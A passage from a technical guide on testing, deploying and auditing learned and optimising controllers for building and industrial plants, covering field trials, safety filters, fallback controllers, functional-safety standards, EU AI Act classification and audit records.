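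Luo and colleagues caught this with unit tests. They wrote down a few dozen relationships that the engineers expected and the data supported. For example, two chillers use more electricity than one at a cooling load of about 700 kW and less at about 2,800 kW. Each test takes a recorded state, changes one action, and compares the predicted change with the expected one. The overall score is

$$M=\operatorname*{mean}_{r}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\;\frac{|\hat\Delta_{d,r}-\Delta_{d,r}|}{n_r}$$

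where $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change for relationship $r$ at data point $d$, $\Delta$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ puts the relationships on a common scale. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model. The team improved it by giving the networks only 50 of the 176 available measurements, and accepted a larger average prediction error in some cases.

A model's average test score can improve even if the model makes a dangerous error. For example, a new model might predict 30 relationships slightly better than the old one but wrongly predict that the water stays cold with every chiller off. The engineer should therefore grade each test that concerns a limit separately, as pass or fail.

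### Searching for the worst case

The perturbation tests described earlier cover only the conditions an engineer chooses. In the simulator, an optimiser can look for trouble instead:

$$\max_{d\in D}\;\max_t\;\big(y_t(d)-y_{\text{limit}}\big)$$

Here $d$ is a scenario, made up of the load, the weather, sensor errors, and equipment failures and their timing. $D$ is the set of scenarios that the engineer considers possible, and $y_t$ is the limited quantity at time $t$. In the cooling plant, such a search might find that the rooms get 1 °C too warm if a chiller trips at the afternoon peak, but 4 °C too warm if the outdoor sensor has also been stuck since the morning. Testing the two faults separately would not reveal this combined effect.

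A search that finds no breach doesn't prove that none exists, because the optimiser may have missed one. The audit record should contain the set $D$, since the search could not have found a hazard outside it.

The simulator may also be wrong. Lademann and colleagues describe a simulator of the factory heating network that its developers had calibrated on real data. Over a two-day check, its total electricity was off by 6% and its total gas by 5%. Those are respectable errors, but the controller trained on it did much worse in the factory:

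| | Rules, simulated 90 days | Learned, simulated 90 days | Rules, real 3 days | Learned, real 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Mean running time per start (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cost less than the rules and kept the water closer to its target. In the factory it cost more, and its shortfall was three times that of the rules. The factory test was short, at three days, and the storage tanks started at different temperatures in the two runs. Even so, there was a warning before the trial. Several of the simulator's calibrated parameters had ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which usually means the calibration is compensating for something missing from the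 model.

### What logs can and cannot show

In a replay, the engineer feeds recorded measurements to the new controller and notes what it would do. This is a good way to find bad data. Luo and colleagues found stuck sensors, physically implausible readings, and sensors whose units didn't match those of the limits. However, the recording doesn't react to the new controller. If the controller would have started a chiller at one o'clock, the temperatures recorded for two o'clock still come from a plant where that chiller hadn't started.

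Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from a log what a different policy would have achieved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the policy that produced the data the logging policy, $\mu$, and the one under study the target policy, $\pi$. A basic method, importance weighting, counts a recorded run more heavily if the target policy would have been more likely to produce it:

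$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)G_i$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward of run $i$. Suppose the old controller picked one of two setpoints at random every five minutes, and the new one always has a definite choice. The two agree for a full hour with a probability of 1 in 4,096. A year has 8,760 hours, so an estimate of hourly results would rest on about two of them.

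With a fixed rule-based controller, $\mu$ is zero for most alternative actions, so weighting can't estimate their results. The engineer can predict those results with a model fitted to the log, but the model then has to extrapolate beyond its data. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that value estimates there can be too high, and a controller that chooses the actions with the highest estimates will choose those with the worst of these errors. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, though the old controller's log was about ten times as large, because with the old data included the model couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use.

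The log also has to contain whatever influenced both the action and the result. If operators started a second chiller whenever they heard about a large event, and the log omits those events, starting a second chiller may appear to make rooms warmer.

A plant can prepare for these tests before it buys a new controller by having its existing rules choose at random, for a few weeks, between two setpoints that the operators already accept. The log will then show the difference between those two setpoints, but it will contain no data on a third.

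### From advice to limited control

In advisory mode, the controller reads live data and recommends actions, but the old controller or the operators still decide. The hotel valve controller described earlier is at this stage. Operators can point out limits that nobody wrote down. However, a record of the advice they chose to follow is biased towards actions they already liked.

Google's data centres went through this stage with a recommendation system introduced in 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned some new practices from the system but found that carrying out its advice took too much effort. The later system acts directly, and its developers confined it to a narrower operating range, which reduced its energy savings. Its improvement over historical performance grew from 12% to about 30%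 in nine months. That comparison is weaker evidence than a trial that alternates between controllers, because it includes the effects of any other changes at the sites.

A clamp might keep the chilled-water setpoint within 1 °C of what the old controller would choose at that moment. Limiting only the change from the previous step isn't enough, because many small steps in one direction can add up to a large change.

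Bezold and colleagues cite DeepMind's data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning (RL) that achieved gains of up to 40%. The primary source, by Gamble and Gao, doesn't support this as it stands. It never mentions RL, and describes neural networks that predict the effects of actions and a search for the lowest energy use within the limits. However, Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, call BCOOLER's core RL algorithm similar to the one in that system, so an auditor can reasonably call it RL by citing them. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) attributes the 40% to the earlier recommendations and adds that critics faulted the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

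Another Google system controlled temperature and airflow on a server floor. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) call it an application of RL, but their paper is titled *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*. The categories overlap, so it's safer to name the system and describe how it chooses actions than to rely on either label.

### Safeguards during control

**Action limits** are the simplest safeguard. A few lines of code outside the policy can cap each setpoint and its rate of change. The limits guarantee that the controller's commands stay within a set range, but they don't guarantee how the plant will respond.

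**A safety filter** predicts that response. It passes the proposed action on if the prediction stays within the limits, and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does:

$$\min_a\;\lVert a-a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y_k(a)+m\le y_{\text{limit}}\;\text{ for } k=1,\dots,K$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the prediction $k$ steps ahead and $m$ is a margin for error. BCOOLER makes a similar check when it chooses an action. It uses ten networks trained from different starting points, and adds the standard deviation of their predictions to the average. Suppose the water must not exceed 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. If the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, the sum is 44.9 °F and BCOOLER keeps the action as an option. It discards the action if the standard deviation is 0.6 °F, because the sum is then 45.2 °F.

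The margin grows when the networks' predictions differ, which usually happens in unfamiliar conditions. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all ten failed to account for the actions, for example, their similar predictions would produce a small margin around a wrong value. While running the plant, BCOOLER also tried promising actions with uncertain outcomes 5% of the time. These actions had to pass the same check, which mattered most for them because of that uncertainty.

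**Switching to a simple verified controller** protects the plant when the learned one fails altogether. Engineers must show that the simple controller can bring the plant back to safety from any state in a defined region, and the switch must happen before the plant leaves that region. Suppose a heating tank must stay above 45 °C, its temperature can fall by 0.2 °C a minute, and the backup boiler takes 15 minutes to deliver heat. The tank can lose 3 °C in that time, so the switch must happen at 48 °C or above. In the factory network, the rules take over only after the tank has passed its limit, and the learned controller resumes automatically when the temperature is back in range. If the learned controller still has the same fault, control could switch back and forth between the two for hours.

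A plant's old rules are the natural fallback, but their years of reliable service are evidence only that they work in the states they normally produce. A learned controller may leave the plant in a different state, such as with an empty cold store and one chiller running on a hot afternoon, so the engineer should test handovers from such states. BCOOLER handed control back automatically if it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or had no action to offer, and staff could also switch it off by hand. After a manual shutdown, somebody had to flip a switch to let it resume. Google's system transfers control gradually to avoid sudden changes.

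The controller's network connection also needs testing. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in a commercial building, where controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms. Unplugging the network cable during a supervised test shows whether the fallback detects the lost connection.

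(None of these safeguards replaces the independent protection layer.)

### How a filter changes the trade-off

The more often a filter acts, the more trade-offs it determines and the further the system's behavior can move from the approved balance. For example, policy B from the compressed-air station could have a filter that starts another compressor whenever it predicts low pressure. The figures for policy B with the filter are invented.

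| | Electricity (€ per day) | Low pressure (min) | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 285 | 4 | 30 |
| B with the filter | 294 | 0 | 48 |

The filter uses €9 of electricity and adds €2.70 of wear, at €0.15 per start, to avoid four minutes of low pressure. This is about €2.93 a minute, more than the €2 the owner approved. The engineer should also compare policies with the filter switched on, because it affects which one is best. Policy A has no low pressure to begin with, and without the filter it costs €4.30 a day more than policy B. The filter reduces that difference to €0.60.

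If low pressure is dangerous, €2.93 may be well worth paying, but the owner has to know about the cost. Liebeskind and colleagues' simulated house shows the same effect, although they did not test a filter. The versions built to enforce the comfort band used more energy.

Filters also make explanations wrong when they change an action, because a reward decomposition explains the action the policy proposed and predicts outcomes as if the policy's later actions will go through unchanged. If the filter replaced "wait" with "start", the operator's screen should show the limit the filter was protecting. For each intervention, the log should contain the proposed action, the action sent to the plant, the limit concerned, the predicted breach, and the estimated loss on each goal. The log should also include small corrections. In the house Mulayim and colleagues studied, for example, software rounded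 each controller's planned setpoint because the thermostat accepted only half-degree steps.

### BCOOLER's live trial

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily so that both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays. The researchers excluded data from the two hours after each handover, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller.

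The researchers then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the trial, which made them harder to improve on.

The average saving depends on the weather. BCOOLER saved more when it was cool and the load was low, and the trials ran mostly between the warm and cool seasons. If a controller saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones, a site with 70% mild hours saves 12%, but one with 30% saves 8%.

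The evidence on limits is less precise. At one of the sites, BCOOLER kept observed quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did, but its breaches could still have been larger. Excluding the handover hours is reasonable when measuring energy, but a safety assessment should include them because the two controllers are most likely to work against each other then. Because the controllers alternated daily on the same machines, the trial can't show whether either one causes slow wear. The trial was also too short to test each safeguard separately, so it doesn't show which ones mattered.

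### Field trials since 2025

Zhan and colleagues trained a controller for the air-cooling units of a commercial data centre from its historical logs, without a simulator. They report energy savings of 14% to 21% over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violation of any safety or operational constraint. Because violations are unacceptable in a working data centre, they compared their method with others in a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. This was sensible, but a testbed with one unit can't reproduce how several units affect each other.

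Mulayim and colleagues ran an MPC controller and a learned controller for one month each in the same occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant setpoint, and after adjusting for weather, MPC cut the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%) and the learned controller cut it by 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%). These intervals are too wide to tell which controller saved more after only a month of each in one house. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

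The two controllers priced comfort differently. Every 12 hours, MPC searched for the lowest price that would keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%, then adjusted it for day or night. The learned controller's reward used a fixed price of $3 per degree-hour, so some of its saving may come from this difference in pricing rather than from better control.

| Trial | Time in control | Energy or cost | Limits and comfort |
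|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER, two chiller plants | About half of three months at each | 9% and 13% less energy | Breaches about as frequent as under the old rules |
| Data-centre air cooling | 2,000 hours | 14–21% less energy | No violations reported |
| House, learned controller | One month | 20.9% less energy | Three reports of discomfort |
| Factory heating network | Three days | 4% higher cost | Three times the temperature shortfall |

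*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes another trial, in which a learned controller ran a real building for a two-month cooling season. It improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Trials like these are still rare. Mulayim and colleagues counted only 43 days of earlier published RL tests in homes, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

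Only BCOOLER's trial alternated the controllers daily, and it is still the best example to follow for a plant that can switch between controllers safely. A plant with large heat stores would need to run each controller for longer at a time, because the effects of the previous controller may last more than two hours.

### Ninety days without a violation

Suppose a controller runs for 90 days without breaking a safety limit. If each day independently has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{90}$. The highest $p$ that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is

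$$p=1-0.05^{1/90}\approx 0.033$$

At 95% confidence, the record therefore can't rule out a violation rate as high as 3.3% a day, or about one violation a month. Three divided by the number of days approximates this upper limit.

The calculation is optimistic. A controller that alternates daily with the old one collects only about 45 days in three months, which raises the bound to 6.4%. Days also aren't independent, because hot weather comes in spells. If the 90 days amount to 18 five-day spells, the record is consistent with violations in up to 15% of spells. The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same throughout, but BCOOLER retrained its networks every day, so its record covers a series of slightly different controllers. The 2,000 hours of Zhan and colleagues are about 83 days, which would give a bound of 3.5% a day even if every day were independent.

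A plant would have to run for about 30 years without an event to show that a hazard occurs less than once in ten years. Creating the dangerous situation on purpose is faster. Suppose a chiller trips twice a year, and the hazard arises only if the controller then responds badly. If engineers stage 60 trips under varied conditions and the controller handles them all, its failure rate is below about 5% at 95% confidence. With two trips a year, that limits the hazard to about one event in ten years. This result depends on knowing how often chillers trip and on staging the trips realistically. Most of the trips would have to be simulated, with a few staged on the plant to check the simulator.

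For anything more serious, the safety case has to rest on the independent protection layer and a systematic analysis of what could go wrong. Near misses also provide warnings that a count of violations leaves out, such as when a controller comes within 1% of a pressure limit every week without ever breaking it.

### What to watch in service

Plants change after the tests end. Luo and colleagues saw chillers lose efficiency over months as deposits built up, then recover at once after cleaning. Sensor readings also drifted slowly, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors. To detect drift, the team compared the temperature of the water leaving a chiller with the temperature in the shared pipe when only that chiller was running. The two should match, so a growing gap suggests a sensor fault.

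The engineer should review these records at least monthly:

- **Sensors and equipment:** differences between paired sensors, the energy each machine uses at a given load, and the error in the controller's predictions.
- **Results for each goal:** the measures in the goal register, compared with the approved ranges. The total reward isn't enough, since a lower electricity bill can hide a rise in starts.
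- **Filter interventions:** how many there were, how large, and which limits they protected. If they increase while the plant's results stay good, the filter is probably covering for a policy that no longer fits the plant.
- **Overrides and fallbacks:** who or what took over, why, and how long it took to return to normal control.

A fair comparison also needs a current baseline. If the old controller runs the plant on one randomly chosen day in every 14, the engineer can tell whether a rise in energy use comes from the new controller or from a worn chiller. The plant loses a little of the saving on those days, but the operators get regular practice with the fallback.

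The plant should set a threshold for each measure in advance, and crossing it should return the controller to the clamped range or to advisory mode. The controller should also return to one of these when the plant installs new equipment or a new version of the controller, and stay there until the earlier tests have been repeated. Nobody can repeat all the tests for a controller that retrains every day, so the unit tests should run automatically, and yesterday's version should stay in place if today's fails.

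## Meeting safety standards and keeping an audit record

Two international standards describe how to decide what protection a hazardous plant needs and how reliable that protection has to be. IEC 61508 covers safety systems built from electrical and programmable equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Regulators and insurers often treat both standards as good practice, although neither is a law.

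### An optimiser outside the safety function

Under IEC 61511, a team lists what could go wrong, estimates how often each event could happen, and compares the resulting risk with what the company accepts. Protection layers must reduce any excess risk to the accepted level. Each automatic safety function, such as a trip, gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a trip that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 means it fails less than one time in 10, SIL 2 less than one time in 100, and so on.

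Suppose the air tank in the compressed-air station could burst if the pressure rose too far, and the company accepts one burst in 20,000 years (all figures here are invented). A control fault pushes the pressure dangerously high once in 10 years, and the relief valve fails to open one time in 100, so without a trip the tank would burst once in 1,000 years. The trip may therefore fail at most one time in 20, which falls within SIL 1.

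Now an optimiser replaces the old rules and stores air at high pressure whenever electricity is cheap. The plant spends more time near the limit, and a fault pushes the pressure too high once a year. With the old trip, the tank would burst once in 2,000 years, ten times as often as the company accepts. The trip must now fail no more than once in every 200 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. The team has to repeat the hazard analysis before installing the optimiser, even though the optimiser is not part of the safety function.

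IEC 61511 also bars the team from assuming that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless that system itself meets the standard. The trip must be separate enough from the control system that a control failure cannot disable it. A safety filter running on the controller's computer would fail with that computer, so it should not count as protection against such a failure.

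### A controller inside the safety function

If the vendor proposes replacing the trip with the learned controller, which would predict the pressure and stop the compressors itself, SIL 2 applies to everything that function depends on, including the sensors, the network and the trained model. Showing with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that the function fails less than one time in 200 would take about 600 realistic demands without a failure, and a retrained model would need new evidence. Testing would not be enough for IEC 61508, which also requires a development process that prevents design faults, from written requirements to verified code. The 2010 edition of its software part marks one use of AI, fault correction, as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. A conventional trip is far easier to verify because it compares one pressure with one number.

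*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and the use of AI to design safety functions. A vendor who claims to comply with it is claiming only to have followed guidance because, according to the certification company Nemko, it contains no mandatory requirements.

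Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the examples part on 11 April 2026, so its publication was not yet close.

### When EU law treats a controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A plant controller can count as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

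In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that solely optimises performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the Act just by describing a controller as an energy saver.

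The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the difference with home heating. Software that tunes combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, but software that only schedules the heating is not, because its failure would mean discomfort or a higher bill. Failure includes drift and late outputs as well as crashes. By this reasoning, the office chiller controller is not a safety component, but a similar controller that cools a reactor might be.

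The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, counts an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. It excludes software that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions. An owner should be careful about comparing a supervisory controller to that software, because the controller acts, while most of the excluded systems only forecast, detect or advise. Among the traffic examples, software that adjusts the lights is high-risk, but software that analyses traffic without triggering changes is not. A heating company whose optimiser sets pump pressures directly should therefore show that a failure of the optimiser would be harmless, and an independent protection layer is the best evidence for that.

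On the infrastructure route, a safety component is high-risk only if the company using the system is also a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft guidelines. The same controller could be high-risk in a city's heating network but not in a factory's. The company does not have to tell the vendor about its designation, but it can demand compliance in its purchasing documents.

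The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is also unclear how much conventional MPC the Act covers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI leave out some established optimisation methods, but the 2026 amendments include "AI systems based on search and optimisation" in a list of system types for assessment bodies.

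### Duties and dates

| Where the controller is a safety component | Applicable rules | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of water, gas, heating or electricity by a designated critical entity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Pressure equipment or gas appliances that need third-party assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery that needs third-party assessment | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to follow | 20 January 2027, and by 2 August 2028 for the AI requirements |
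| Nowhere, because its failure endangers nobody | No high-risk duties | – |

The amendments mainly moved the deadlines and left the Act's core requirements as they were, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. For a high-risk controller, these include:

- **Transparency.** The plant must be able to interpret the controller's output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the controller's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.
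- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the controller's limits, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. The plant has to give this task to people with the necessary training and authority.
- **Logs.** The controller must record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the plant must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

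A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include a city's water utility, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The amendments do not specify whether setting a new weight or retraining a model is a significant change, so an owner who relies on this exemption should get legal advice before doing either.

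The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, requires third-party assessment of safety functions that rely on machine learning and keep evolving. For control systems of this kind, it also requires records of safety-related decisions to be kept for one year. Under the amendments, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on logs, transparency and human oversight. The AI Act articles it must reflect don't include Article 26, which sets the duties of the company that uses the system.

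Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cyber security agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which applies whether or not a controller is high-risk. The guidance gives two examples of significant risks: process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. An auditor can look for drift in the plant's records of the controller's prediction errors, and for bypasses in the log of disabled trips.

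### What none of these rules requires

None of these standards, laws or guidelines requires anyone to explain how a controller trades electricity against service or wear. They are meant to protect people and property, so a controller that wears out a compressor two years early may still comply with all of them.

The AI Act's closest requirement to documenting trade-offs is in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for a high-risk system. The provider must document what the system "is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. A provider could arguably satisfy this with a list of weights, which mean little without their scales and units. The documentation is meant for authorities and assessment bodies, so the operator may never see it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it expressly excludes critical infrastructure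 from that right.

A plant that wants its controller's trade-offs explained has to arrange for this in the purchase contract, which should give the auditor access to the reward or objective, a copy of the controller that can run offline, and the logs. These are hard to obtain after the sale, when the vendor has little reason to agree.

### The audit record

| Part | Contents | Question it answers |
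|---|---|---|
| Approved balance | Goal register, exchange rates, who approved them and why, objections | What did the owners agree to? |
| Objective and limits | Formula, weights, scaling ranges, units, penalties, horizon or discount factor, with version numbers | Does the code match the approval? |
| Outside prices | Tariff, fuel and product prices, with start dates | Did the balance move without a new version? |
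| Model and training data | Plant model or network, simulator, dates of the data, exclusions, training settings | What conditions did the controller learn from? |
| Decisions | Inputs, proposed action, action sent, and the explanation the operator saw | Why did the controller act? |
| Interventions | Filter corrections, overrides and fallbacks, with reasons and duration | Who or what made the final choice? |
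| Tests | Version, scenarios, results and failures | What does the evidence cover? |

For an optimising controller, the record of each decision should include the binding limits, their shadow prices and any limits the controller dropped. For a learned controller, the record should include the predicted value of each main alternative for each goal, if the vendor can supply these values.

The log must store measurements and forecasts as the controller received them. Plants often correct their data later, and a corrected reading would make a reasonable response to a faulty sensor look like a mistake. After the nitrogen accident at the air separation plant, for example, an auditor who saw only corrected readings could not have reconstructed the controller's moves.

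A good test of the record is to rerun the controller on 20 randomly chosen past decisions, using the stored version and inputs. If any action differs from the original, the record is missing something. It could be the random seed, if the controller sometimes explores, or the solver's time limit, because a faster computer may find a better plan before time runs out.

The log needs little storage, since a controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, and at 2 kilobytes each they take up about 210 megabytes. The legal minimum of six months is much too short to answer questions about machine wear, so the plant should keep the log at least until it has replaced the machines concerned.

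If the vendor will not reveal the objective, a third party can hold a sealed copy of the file that contains it, and the plant can record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. The auditor can then use the hash to confirm that the installed file is the approved one, but not to judge whether the objective is any good.

### Which changes reopen which tests

IEC 61511 requires a formal procedure for changes to the safety system. An optimiser outside that system needs one too, because a small edit to it can change the plant's behaviour. After a change, engineers should revisit every test whose result depended on what changed.

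| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weight, penalty or scaling range | Exchange rates, switch points, the range of each term, and a simulated year compared with the goal register |
| Tariff or product price | Switch points, and the expected result for each goal |
| Limit | Approval by its owner, a check that all limits can hold together, and the search for worst cases |
| Retrained model with the same reward | Unit tests, simulation, replay, switch points and values for each goal, then a period in the clamped range |
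| Sensor | Comparison with a second sensor, and replay with the new readings |
| Safety filter or its margin | The search for worst cases, and exchange rates with the filter on |
| Operator's explanation screen | The test of overrides |
| Trip setting | Hazard analysis and the safety system's own procedure, before anything else |

The hazard analysis should also be reopened if a new limit or weight moves the plant closer to a trip, as the optimiser did with the air tank. Temporary limits should expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to restore the old ones.

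The procedure has to allow for controllers that retrain every day, since managers cannot approve every new model. They can instead approve the training method, the automatic tests and the largest permitted change in each exchange rate. A person must approve any model outside those bounds before it is used. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning does not require a new conformity assessment if the provider specified the change in advance and the original assessment covered it.

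### A new electricity tariff

Suppose the compressed-air station runs an optimising controller that reads the electricity tariff. The owner has approved €2 per minute of low pressure and €0.15 per start. Then the price of electricity rises by 30%.

| Policy | Starts per day | Low pressure (min) | Total cost before (€ per day) | Total cost after (€ per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 301.80 | 391.80 |
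| B | 30 | 4 | 297.50 | 383.00 |
| C | 90 | 5 | 299.50 | 382.30 |
| D | 45 | 5 | 298.75 | 383.35 |

The controller switches from B to C on the first day of the new tariff, and the compressors start three times as often. An auditor who compares the software, weights and limits with the approved versions will find no difference. C is also cheaper than B at the approved prices, because it saves €11.70 of electricity a day and adds €9 in wear and €2 in low-pressure costs.

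But the choice now depends much more closely on the price of a start, which is an estimate. It assumes that the parts that wear out with each start last about 20,000 starts. Under the old tariff, B was the better choice even allowing for a sizeable error in that figure. Under the new one, C is better if the parts last more than about 18,600 starts, and B if they last fewer, so an estimate of "about 20,000" is not precise enough to justify choosing C. At 90 starts a day, the parts would also reach 20,000 starts in about seven months instead of 22.

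The plant manager could cap starts at 45 a day, which would return the controller to B. At the approved prices, the cap would cost €0.70 a day, or about €256 a year, and avoid nearly 22,000 starts a year. That is a low price for protection in case the assumed lifetime is wrong, at least until the maintenance manager has checked the repair records. If the plant manager prefers C, someone should first check how many starts an hour the motors can take.

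A learned controller that does not read the tariff would instead keep running B, so its log would look the same as before. But after allowing for the extra minute of low pressure, choosing B over C now costs €9.70 a day instead of €7. With 60 starts avoided, the controller's exchange rate has risen from about €0.12 to €0.16 per start, which is above the approved €0.15.

The engineer could have predicted both results when the owner approved the prices. If nothing else changes, B is the cheapest policy as long as the electricity price stays between about 29% below and 22% above the old tariff. The audit record should contain this range, and whoever signs the electricity contract should have to check it. Even if a new tariff has the same average price, its afternoon price can be outside the range if it is more than 22% higher. The optimising controller might then run C only in the afternoons,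 and comparing average prices would not show why.
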